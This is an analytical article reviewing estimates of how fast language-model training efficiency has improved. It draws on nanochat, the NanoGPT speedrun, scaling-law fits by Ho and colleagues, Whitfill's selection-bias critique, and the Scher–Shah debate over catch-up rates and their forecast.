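Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since produced a result like the AlexNet one for a language model. His open-source project nanochat trains a small chatbot from scratch, with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as its target. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), said that training GPT-2 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. nanochat's leaderboard later listed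 a time of 2.76 hours, which would cost about $66 at the same hourly price.

The 600× is a fall in price and the 44× is a fall in FLOP, so they aren't directly comparable. Prices can fall much faster than FLOP. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, while in their data the FLOP needed fell only tenfold in four years.

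Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the 600× might break down, as a check on his wider classification of efficiency gains:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and set-up | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes offers this split only as plausible and says he did not check it in detail. Removing the hardware factor leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year. Optimisation mostly gets more out of the chips without reducing the number of operations, so removing it too leaves a fall in FLOP of about 40×, or 1.7× a year. A 16-month halving time gives the same yearly rate, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck.

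Hans Gundlach of the MIT group would change at least two of the factors. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026), Gundlach estimates that compute per dollar improved about tenfold between the chips that trained GPT-2 and the H100. Using 10× for hardware instead of 6× leaves only 60× for everything else.

Gundlach also doubts that the text itself improved so much. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text ten or more times, whereas recent reproductions make a single pass through more text. If OpenAI had gathered a larger dataset and known how much to use, it could have saved much of the compute without better text. He guesses that better quality alone, for a fixed amount of data, gave a 2× to 4× gain. Even that may depend on the tests, since FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that nanochat trains on, may resemble the test questions more closely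 than GPT-2's training text did.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the question of data by keeping the dataset fixed. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, entrants race to train a small language model on a standard set of web text until its loss falls to 3.28, using eight H100 chips. The improvements range from new algorithms to code written for the particular hardware, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025). The first program took 45 minutes. By February 2026 the record was 95.2 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026), a paper about the AI system that set it. Training became 28 times faster in 21 months, or almost 7× a year.

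Gundlach gets a much lower rate, about 1.6× a year, from nearly the same total. The contest started from a reproduction of GPT-2, so he treats the improvement, which he rounds to 30×, as the field's progress over the seven years since 2019. This makes sense to the extent that entrants were applying ideas other researchers had already found. But the contest also produced new ideas, such as Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 later used. The 1.6× is therefore a long-run average that depends on the choice of starting year, and is a poor measure of how fast the contest itself has moved.

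Gundlach notes that his result is "suspiciously close" to the 1.58× a year he derives from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the paper's experiments give a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate gives 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models and that the experiments missed some real improvements. If he adds a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it, the speedrun rate rises to about 2.2× a year.

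He also finds that nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from using fewer FLOP, with only about 1.1× from running the same operations faster. The 1.1× figure is probably too low. Byrnes mentions that an update to PyTorch, the software library the programs run on, made training 9% faster, and *Aster* reports a further 1.6% from better low-level code. Those two changes alone would account for the whole 1.1×. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record, so some error is likely.

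The gains look similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller models. Some of the tricks probably work only at the size entrants tuned them for. Gundlach sees no sign in the data of improvements that grow with scale, so the speedrun can't show how much such improvements have helped frontier models.

Analysts disagree about whether the speedrun is running out of gains. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tested the sequence of records for a change in trend and found one at about the twelfth record. Each doubling in the number of records cut training time by about 43% before that point and by about 31% after it. Recent improvements have been small, and those contributed by three AI systems ranged from 0.9% to 1.6%.

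Gundlach, by contrast, says that progress has recently sped up, and thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, at least if the rules allow larger changes to the model's design. The two views are compatible if records now come more often, since the commenter counted records and Gundlach meant calendar time. But there is some evidence that progress has slowed in calendar time too. According to a 2025 post listed in Gwern's *‘experience curve’ directory*, the record time fell 20% in three months, which is about 2.4× a year, well below the contest's average of almost 7×. Runs now last about a minute and a half, so start-up and data loading will take a growing share of the time. Gundlach therefore recommends tracking FLOP and the amount of training text instead of seconds.

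## Statistical estimates from published model results

Reproducing an old model gives a rate for one task and one target. Researchers can cover many more cases by using published results to estimate how performance depends on a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and its release date. They attribute any improvement that size and text can't explain to better methods. This needs few new experiments, but nobody chose the published models for this comparison, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions behind the fit.

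### A scaling law that includes the date

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the much-cited rate of 3× a year for pre-training. They gathered scores for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For 231 of the models, released between 2012 and 2023, they also had the publication date, parameter count and amount of training text. The scores measure loss on three standard text datasets, two of them drawn from Wikipedia.

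The starting point is a scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The terms with N and D are the extra loss from the model's finite size and the finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If β were 0.5, for example, four times as much text would halve the term with D.

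This law describes one fixed method. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. If β′ is 0.7, one token in 2021 is as effective as two tokens in 2020.

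β′ comes indirectly from two fitted slopes. The first, β, is about 0.040 and describes how the data term falls as text increases. The second, about 0.036 a year, describes how the same term falls over time. Dividing the second by the first gives a β′ of 0.9. The equivalent figures for parameters are 0.068 and 0.004, so α′ is only about 0.06. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to 0.96 a year for effective compute, which is a factor of about 2.6 a year, or a doubling in just under nine months.

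Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled versions of the data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14.

That interval assumes the chosen formula is right. The paper compares around 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The preferred version drops E, which could not be estimated well from the data, and explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Pooling the ten best versions gives nearly the same median halving time, 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold efficiency gain each year.

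They also made a cruder check by tracking the compute that later models needed to match three older ones. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The average is close to the main estimate, but the halving time varies widely with the choice of target model.

Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code after publication, but fixing it barely changed the estimates. Newer data had a larger effect on the uncertainty. The appendix to the Epoch AI newsletter essay keeps the central estimate of 3× a year but gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, or halving times of about 20 months to 2 months. The earlier interval of 5 to 14 months is much too narrow.

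### What the fit attributes to methods

Between 2014 and 2023, the estimated rate compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each improvement contributed to the fall in loss, averaging over the orders in which the improvements could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the gains to more compute and 5–40% to better algorithms.

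"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that switching to the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, was equivalent to using about 7× more compute, with an interval of 3.3× to 46×. This was the largest single improvement the paper examined, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

No pair of models in the dataset shows a saving of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. Observing such a saving would require a very large model trained with early methods, which nobody had the compute to build. The total therefore chains together smaller gains from different years and scales. Ho and colleagues warned that this ignores scale-dependence, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later reinterpreted their 8-month figure in terms of scale-dependence.

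The estimate covers only pre-training, and it includes gains from better training text as well as better algorithms, because the formula can't distinguish them. Changes in testing practice also affect the estimate, since newer models are usually tested with longer passages before the word they predict, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation in the paper, the yearly fall in loss from longer passages could be 10–60% as large as the fall from algorithmic progress.

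### Why compute and date are hard to separate

New models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the data provide little basis for estimating how much each contributed to the improvement. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Take an invented benchmark on which the best model gains 10 points a year while training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The share left for better methods depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth:

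| Value of 10× compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain left for methods | Implied efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 points | 3 points | 2× a year |
| 5 points | 3.5 points | 6.5 points | 20× a year |

Both rows fit the history of the best models perfectly. To choose between them, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such as small models with recent methods or huge models with old ones. Small models with recent methods exist, but few huge models use old methods, for the same reason that nobody can observe a 22,000× saving.

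In the 2024 paper, neither the yearly slope for parameters nor the one for data differs significantly from zero. When one slope rose in the resampled fits, the other fell, so their combined effect stayed fairly stable. The overall halving time is therefore more reliable than the split between parameters and data, which attributes over 90% of the gain to more efficient use of data. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

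The data are also too limited to show whether progress has sped up. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change at the start of 2017, they estimated much faster progress afterwards. When they allowed it to change in 2016 or in any year from 2018 to 2020 instead, the estimated rate changed only slightly.

### Laboratories that differ in the same year

The 2024 formula makes efficiency depend only on the date. Taken literally, it implies that every laboratory that published in June 2022 had equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows why this assumption matters even if the differences between laboratories average out to zero each year.

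The problem arises because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models have low loss for both reasons, but the fit accounts only for the extra data and attributes the whole reduction to it. This overstates the effect of data. The gain over time then appears equivalent to less extra data, so the estimate of progress is too low.

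The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one. If that is the usual pattern, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress. Whitfill doesn't claim to know which pattern is more common.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found, and varied the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93%, close to the published value, when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of the error depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

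He also makes a rougher calculation, which has had more attention. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. The estimate of progress in data efficiency has β in the denominator, so using the experimental value would make that estimate about nine times smaller.

This "factor of nine" applies to a growth rate, not to the 3× yearly gain. Using 0.37 in the arithmetic above, with everything else unchanged, lowers the growth rate for data from 0.9 to about 0.1. The gain in effective compute falls from 2.6× to about 1.2× a year, and the halving time rises from under nine months to more than four years. If that were right, better methods would have contributed very little compared with the growth in compute.

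The factor of nine probably isn't right. The experiments measure how quickly loss approaches its floor, E, while the preferred 2024 formula has no floor. The part of the loss above a floor shrinks faster in percentage terms than the whole loss, so the two values of β could differ without any selection bias. Ho and colleagues thought this explained little, because putting E back hardly changed their results, but that isn't a strong test when E is so poorly estimated. Their own explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument" and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Going by the simulation, which is a better guide to how his objection affects the 2024 estimate, the estimated growth rate could be too high or too low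 by a factor of two or more.

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho accepts the point, calling the assumption of equal quality across laboratories "clearly false" and the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill's general argument applies to almost any estimate from published models. To address the problem, he suggests that researchers either run experiments in which they assign the compute or the algorithm themselves, or look for events that changed how much compute a laboratory used without changing its methods.

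### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a long way from the abilities forecasters care about. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates efficiency from its combined benchmark scale instead. Ho and colleagues model each score as

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope belongs to the benchmark and determines how sharply its scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

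Models can be compared even if they don't have scores on all the same benchmarks. If an old model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects them. The dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce these scores. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rises by about 0.55 units a year.

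Ho and colleagues use dates and amounts of compute only after building the scale, when they estimate efficiency. To isolate the effect of compute, they compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, better methods added about 0.30 units a year at fixed compute. Dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives an efficiency gain of 0.77 orders of magnitude, or about 6×, a year.

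This design addresses part of Whitfill's objection. Within one family, the laboratory and its methods stay the same, so differences in skill can't distort the value of compute. But the result rests on twelve models from a single company. The Llama and Llama 2 families imply 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20× because its scores rose less with compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

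The paper reports several alternatives to its main estimate:

| Method | Estimate a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Value of compute from the Llama families, tracking the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same, tracking the models with the best methods for their compute | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| The main method with distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family added | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Value of compute from all models together, ignoring date | 2.7× or 3.5× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
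| Ordinary least squares, fitting compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The difference between 3.5× and 20× illustrates the identification problem. Both estimates use models from many developers. A fit that ignores the date attributes improvements from better methods to compute, so a tenfold increase in compute appears to be worth about 0.51 units. Adding the date to the fit reduces this to roughly 0.28 units. That change, less than a factor of two, accounts for most of the gap between the two rates.

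Direct comparison avoids estimating the value of compute, but it leaves few models to compare. The 400× estimate comes from nine models in one narrow band of capability, while two other bands give 2×. Ho and colleagues also mention GPT-5, which used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and came out about a month later with similar performance. If compute requirements fell that much every month, the improvement would be 244-million-fold a year.

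The paper describes its results as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them, though its ranges are so wide that few estimates would be inconsistent. Its main method also assumes that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale, and there was not enough data to test that.

### Capability has no natural unit

Critics on the forums raised a more basic objection in 2026. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, because capability has no unit like those for length. The gaps between models on a combined scale come from the S-shaped curve the researchers chose, and other curves may fit equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced theirs with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained the scores about as well.

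Claims about the pace or acceleration of capability depend on the scale used to measure it. If four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, relabelling them 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps their ranking but turns steady progress into exponential progress. The Rosetta Stone paper, for example, finds that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. That may be a real acceleration, but it may also reflect the many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning that appeared around then, which would separate the new reasoning models more sharply than older tests did.

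Most efficiency claims are less vulnerable to this objection because they compare compute at equal performance. If a new model matches an old one's score with a tenth of the compute, the scores stay equal under any rescaling that preserves their order, so the saving is still tenfold. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the 44× figure for AlexNet or to the NanoGPT speedrun. It also barely affects the 2024 estimate, because loss is a defined quantity that doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale.

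The 6× estimate depends partly on the scale used to measure capability. Ho and colleagues measured the value of compute in the Llama families and applied it to much more capable models. This works only if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and whether it does depends on the scale. The low value of compute in the Llama 3.1 family could even come from the scale itself, if it understates the differences between models at that level.

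The same objection applies to reading effective compute as a measure of capability, because ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

Whether two models get the same overall score depends on which benchmarks are used to calculate it. Claude models, for example, do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. Two models with the same overall score may therefore perform very differently on the task a forecaster cares about, and the compute saving for that task could be quite different from the one estimated from overall scores.

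### Anson Ho's best guess

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, gave his own estimate in the Epoch AI newsletter. Counting all training compute, including post-training, he thinks software progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Ho believes the rate is at least several times a year mainly because different approaches keep producing estimates that high, which he doubts is a coincidence. Besides the 3× and 6× estimates, he lists 3× from a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and a median of 16× from Aaron Scher's study of the models that reach a given capability with the least compute. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho worked on two of the four studies, Scher's relies on Epoch AI's compute figures, and a bias common to all studies of published models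 would not cancel out.

Ho also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He uses other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement, and gets an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. This simple comparison supports rapid progress, but even the top of its range is only half his central estimate.

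Ho doesn't derive the 10× from these numbers. He goes above 3× partly because the existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, where developers have recently put much of their effort. If pre-training supplies 3× a year, everything else would have to supply another 3.3× to reach 10×. Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend. He also lowers his estimate slightly to account for developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

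Ho sees a difficulty with his own estimate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so his estimate implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency between them. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain. Ho thinks better data made up most of the difference, and that some algorithmic improvements became more valuable as compute grew, but he isn't sure that either explanation fully accounts for it.

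If his rate also holds at the frontier, multiplying it by the 5× annual growth in training compute gives 50× annual growth in effective compute. The same calculation with his 80% interval gives a range of 10× to 250×.

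## The cheapest model at each level of capability

Aaron Scher's estimate of 16× a year, one of the higher ones behind Ho's guess, uses a much simpler method than the statistical fits. Scher, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, measured catch-up directly by tracking the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score. MIRI published the estimate in December 2025 under a title that gives a higher number, 60×, which Scher got by averaging the same data differently.

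### Record lows in training compute

The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, and Scher kept only the models whose figures Epoch AI marks as "Confident" or "Likely". These models date from March 2023 to September 2025. He set score levels every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each level, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

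At level 30, for example, 31 models qualified. The first came out in late December 2024, and four later ones each set a new low, the last in September 2025. The line through these five points falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 17×. The points span only eight and a half months, in which the line falls about 7×, so the yearly figure assumes the same pace over a full year.

| Score level | Models on the line | Fall in compute a year | Scher's weight |
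|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. The mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 1.76, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Taking earlier studies into account as well, he estimates 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

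Levels 25 and 45 account for almost all of the gap between 16× and 57×. Without them, the weighted mean would be 17×. At level 45, the line falls about 330-fold in under seven months, and Scher's method extends that rate to a full year, which gives 30,000×.

The levels are also less independent than they look, because a model that scores 47 counts at every level up to 45. The lines for levels 15, 20 and 25 all end on the same day in July 2025, and the lines for levels 30 to 50 all end on the same day in September, so the last point on every line in a group is probably the same cheap model.

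Only levels 5, 15 and 20 have more than two years of data, and their figures are 16×, 11× and 8.6×. The dataset has no usable figures for the weaker and cheaper models before GPT-4, so GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model at all three levels. This probably makes the figures for levels 5 and 15 too high. GPT-4 probably was the first model to reach level 20, so 8.6× is arguably the best single figure in the table, and it is close to Ho's 10×.

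### Grok 3, Llama 3.1 and a withdrawn objection

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on LessWrong that the result depended on two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Many people believe that both companies made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute. If a line starts from such a model, almost any competently built later model will look like a breakthrough. Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

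Scher had already recalculated each slope with one model left out at a time. Llama 3.1 405B was on only one line, at level 25, and wasn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 had more influence, but the slope at level 45 was still more than 3,000× a year without it. Neither model was on the lines for levels 30, 35 and 40, which had slopes of 17× to 26×. Scher then reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

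Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong. He still thought the drop in the mean was large for what was probably the effect of one model, so he preferred the median. He also still considered the method unreliable, because its results range from 2× to 30,000× a year and change a lot with choices that shouldn't matter. With only the "Confident" compute figures, the slopes range from 1.2× to 19,000×. With every available figure, including the one for Grok 4, the highest slope is above 10¹⁶. Grok 4 and GPT-5 caused the same problem in Ho and colleagues' data.

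Scher answered that the spread made him distrust any particular number. But most of the slopes were still well above the 3× he had believed before, and he said he should have known that 3× was too low because it covered only pre-training. Shah accepted this. Anson Ho takes a similar position in his essay for Epoch AI. He sets the extreme slopes aside and looks at the median, but says the extreme slopes somewhat undermine his trust in the approach.

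The method has a bias that dropping outliers can't fully remove. A list of record lows can only go down, so errors in the compute figures look like progress. Suppose six models all took exactly 10 units of compute to train, and outsiders estimate 12, 16, 9, 14, 6 and 11 units, in order of release. The record lows are 12, 9 and 6, so the compute needed appears to have halved although nothing improved. Errors like these inflated early versions of Scher's analysis, which gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He corrected the errors he found, but smaller ones would be hard to spot.

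Missing compute estimates for closed models could bias the result in either direction. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but there is no good estimate of how much it used. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might not have been on the line, and the slope would have been gentler. If a late, efficient model is missing, the line ends too high and the measured rate is too low. Shah expected the second effect to be larger.

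Other readers found smaller problems. Artificial Analysis had estimated some of the index scores, especially for older models, by a method it had not explained. Scher replied that using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested, gave a median of 17× and a weighted mean of about 70×. He had also criticised the Epoch Capabilities Index for often relying on only two benchmarks per model. A commenter, apparently from Epoch AI, pointed out that the minimum is four. Scher found he had looked at the wrong table and withdrew the criticism.

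### Training for the test

Shah had three more reasons to think the estimate too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, a practice forum writers call "benchmaxxing". Test questions also leak into the training text over time. Both raise later models' scores more than their other abilities, so a small new model can match an old one on the index and still be worse in ordinary use. Shah guessed that leakage mattered less than benchmaxxing. The third reason, the use of reasoning models, concerns the cost of running a model.

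Nobody has measured how much benchmark targeting inflates the catch-up rate. Ho thinks this targeting should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical, because models generalise to some extent. He adds that Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of software progress partly for this reason, and that Tom Davidson made a similar argument in his work on how fast AI might take off.

A milder form of targeting affects Scher's data even if every developer is honest. The index gave heavy weight to recent benchmarks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Almost nobody trained models for that in 2023, and GPT-4's score is low partly because OpenAI had no reason to do so. Some of the measured saving therefore comes from developers deciding to teach a new skill. Scher accepts this because he cares about the tasks people will want done at the time, and he thinks judging new models on tests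 that no longer matter to anyone would be no better.

The yearly rates are risky to compound. One LessWrong commenter compares the usual way of counting progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Multiplying the three gains would wrongly suggest that the farm grows a thousand times as much fruit.

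### Cheaper to train, dearer to run

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which raises their scores and the compute used for each answer. Scher used every model's score at its highest reasoning setting but counted only training compute, so his figures leave out the extra compute used to answer.

His own check on the 60× rate shows how large it can be. He compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart:

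| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Text written while taking the index's tests | 8.5 million tokens | about 60 million tokens |
| Cost of running the tests | about $3.40 | about $38 |

The newer model scored higher with one-eleventh of the training compute, which fits a rate of 60× a year quite well. But Scher estimates that it cost 11 times as much to run through the tests. Prices vary a lot between providers, and at Alibaba's own price it would have cost $151.

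Scher saw no problem in counting reasoning as progress, since an analysis of earlier years would have included gains from the transformer and nobody would have subtracted them. He also argued that running costs matter little for the most dangerous uses. In one study, a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which is small next to many attackers' budgets. Shah replied that a catch-up rate is meant to track the cost of a given benefit. Training compute used to be a good stand-in for that cost, but it no longer is now that a developer can train a model less and let it reason longer. He agreed that the tasks models do today are cheap in absolute terms, but thought forecasters should look at the hardest work currently worth paying for, where running costs do matter.

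Shah is right about what the number means, but reasoning can't explain all of it. Scher also compared the two Qwen models before the later stages of training, on a different set of benchmarks, and their scores were very close. Most of that pair's elevenfold saving therefore came from pre-training, though this is only one pair from one company.

### A forecast without a yardstick

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah said that settling a bet would take more of his time than the stakes could justify, and he posted his own forecast instead. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, which Scher listed with a score of 65.9 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. They predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would score 65 by 29 September 2026.

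| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× (4× to 63×) |

After a long argument, the two differed by less than a factor of two. Shah said he expected the index to overstate what he would call catch-up progress, so his forecast was higher than his estimate of the underlying rate.

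The date has passed, and neither of them appears to have published a result. The forecast can't be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index within weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 came out in January 2026 without three of the ten original benchmarks. By late September only three of the ten remained, making up a quarter of the total weight, and a new version in October dropped those too. The scale also changed, and no model could reach 65 when version 4.0 came out. The news site The Decoder reported that the best model scored 50 on that version, compared with 73 on the one before.

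The baseline may also have been wrong. LLMBase, a site that collects model data, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's results on the ten original benchmarks in *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, and their unweighted average is 57. An aggregator's figures are weak evidence, but if these are right, the model never reached 65 on the old index.

Later models give only weak evidence about the forecast. Willison, in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on only 1.9 trillion tokens of text, and Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. Training the new model on that much text would have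 taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the forecast's starting point. The new model is also probably much better than the one Scher and Shah started from, so a model trained with less compute may have met their target.

Running the ten old benchmarks on recent models trained with little compute could still settle the question, as could switching to another scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model's score on that index as 144, and about a hundred models now score at least as high. Both approaches would require training-compute estimates for models released in 2026, and hardly any exist.

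### Five years at the same compute

Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gave 2× to 5× a year, avoids several of these problems. It covers five years instead of a few months. It also holds training compute fixed while the score changes, so it doesn't depend on which model set a record low.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation lists 20.9 billion parameters for the model, of which only 3.6 billion are used for each token. To use as much training compute as GPT-3, a far larger model, it must have trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as much text.

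Ho's range implies a total gain of between 40-fold and 4,000-fold. Scher's median, sustained over the same five years, would give a gain of about 2,000,000-fold. Progress may have sped up after 2023, when Scher's data begin. The two calculations also differ in method, since Ho estimated how much more compute the older GPT methods would need to reach a new score, while Scher measured how much less compute newer methods need to reach an old one.

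The rate from the GPT-3 comparison could be too low. A model trained on about 4,000 tokens for each parameter it uses takes little compute to run, but a larger model trained on less text would have performed better for the same training compute. The rate could also be too high, if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b partly on a larger model's outputs or trained it to do well on exams like MMLU. Because it uses only one pair of models and one exam, the comparison mainly shows that a method other than Scher's can also find a rate of several times a year.

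### What fast catch-up changes

A catch-up rate tells a forecaster how long a capability stays expensive. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If chip prices stayed the same, training a model of equal ability would later cost roughly this much:

| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $170 million | $56 million | $19 million |
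| 9× | $56 million | $6 million | $700,000 |
| 20× | $25 million | $1.3 million | $60,000 |
| 60× | $8 million | $140,000 | $2,300 |

At 3× a year, only well-funded companies could achieve the same result three years later, whereas at 20× a small team could. The later columns are speculative, because most of the steep slopes come from less than a year of data, and the costs leave out experiments and staff.

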